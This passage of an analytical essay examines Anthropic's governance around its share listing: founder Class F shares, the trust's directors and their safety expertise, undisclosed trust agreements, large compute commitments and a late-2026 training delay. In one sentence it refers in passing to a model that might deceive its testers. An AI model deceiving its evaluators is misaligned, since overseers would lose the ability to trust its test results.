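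These examples are reasonable evidence of the founders' intentions but weaker evidence that they needed Class F, because Anthropic made those choices before Class F existed. The better argument for Class F is that a listed company will face shareholders who never chose the mission, and a founder group with a secure majority can ignore them. But the trust's four directors already protect the company against much of that pressure, and they answer to people who have no shares to sell. Class F adds protection for three seats and a veto over anything the trust's directors might propose to stockholders.

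The founders' power to vote down a merger could be useful if a future group of trustees elected directors who wanted to sell Anthropic to a reckless competitor. The trust's directors could also refuse to propose a sale that the founders wanted. Requiring both groups to agree to a sale protects better against a single bad decision than relying on either group alone. Stopping work on a dangerous model needs only the board's approval, and the trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three if all four are in place and agree.

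Critics doubt they would agree. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them remain, and thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic names AI safety first among the fields in which the trustees are meant to have expertise. The four trustees at the time of the listing have backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics. Their directors come from Netflix, Novartis and the White House. In October, Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's new safety and risk committee.

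Not every trustee who chooses directors needs to understand how a model might deceive its testers. Bernanke knows a great deal about running an independent institution under political and financial pressure, and Stubbs can presumably follow a technical argument. A trust can also hire advisers. But Anthropic's own researchers will usually know more about its models than any outsider, so trustees and directors without a technical background may have to rely on the people they oversee. The OpenAI Foundation has at least put two specialists, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, on its safety committee.

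Secrecy makes the criticism harder to answer. In October loops called for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed. The voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint certain directors, and the trust agreement might include a way to dissolve the trust. Anthropic also did not say who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment to the board, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had.

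It is hard to think of a good reason to hide how trustees lose their power, though a company may have good reasons to keep some commercial terms private. Employees might rely on the trust when deciding where to work, and governments when deciding how closely to regulate the company. Because of the listing, much more of the structure is public now than in 2023. Publishing every agreement that binds the trust would let outsiders quickly check Mowshowitz's reading.

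Anthropic's contractual commitments may constrain the trust's directors as much as any voting rule. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would more than cover that first year. But if the board wanted to slow Anthropic down for several years, the company would still owe its suppliers, which include some of its largest shareholders. Zinner notes that these suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, and that there is no evidence they have used those rights to pressure the company.

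### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, ten days after the offering closed, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is some evidence that management will accept a modest delay for safety without waiting for its competitors, although Mowshowitz had read the S-1 a month earlier as saying that the company would not slow down on its own.

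The delay is very little evidence about the trust. Amodei announced it as chief executive, and the trustees have no authority over training schedules. Their four directors may have encouraged the delay or had no reason to object. Even a board elected entirely by the founders could have made the same choice, since a founder proposed it. A useful test would be a delay that the trust's directors imposed over the founders' opposition, followed by an attempt to overrule those directors.
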